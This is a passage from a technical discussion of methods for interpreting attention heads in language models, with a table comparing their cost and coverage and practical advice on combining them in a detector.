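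Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for layers that spread a set of computations over a smaller number of heads. Luger and colleagues want an example that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are combined. In May 2026 they wrote that they knew of no confirmed case in a real large language model. Attention to recent tokens doesn't meet their standard, because it is visible in each head separately. There is good evidence that behaviours span heads, but it is less clear how often this makes individual heads misleading.

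*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gets around the problem by training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections disappear. Accounting for 90% of the attention-based influence between two features then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

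### Cost and coverage

| Method | Requirements | What it adds | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | Attention weights and a choice of token groups | Which part of the text a head reads | What information it takes from there |
| Induction score | One run on a repeated sequence | Whether a head follows a known pattern | Looser matching, and whether the model uses the head |
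| Examples sorted by maximum weight | Runs on many texts, and time to read them | Behaviours nobody specified in advance | How the head recognises its target |
| QK attribution | Autoencoders for the layers studied | Which features produce a score | Competition between tokens, and reconstruction errors |
| Replacement layers or split weights | Training on a large body of text | Behaviours that span heads | Behaviour the replacement fails to reproduce |

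The methods need very different amounts of computation and data. Once the attention weights are available, PAIR takes about 0.2 milliseconds per turn. Its classifiers train in about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, although they need 1,600 labelled conversations for a dataset the size of ToolBench's. He and colleagues trained their replacement layers on 800 million tokens of unlabelled text, and each layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

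Methods that require more compute also fail to capture everything the model does. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that their method marked as important for each token, the reduced model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training.

Attention shares are a sensible first addition to entropy in a detector. Methods that need more compute are worth using only when an explanation is needed, and the simpler measures can then narrow the search. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, a single attention score has 10,000 feature pairs, so it makes sense to choose a few heads and positions by maximum weight before applying QK attribution. An intervention can then target the feature pairs that QK attribution identifies.
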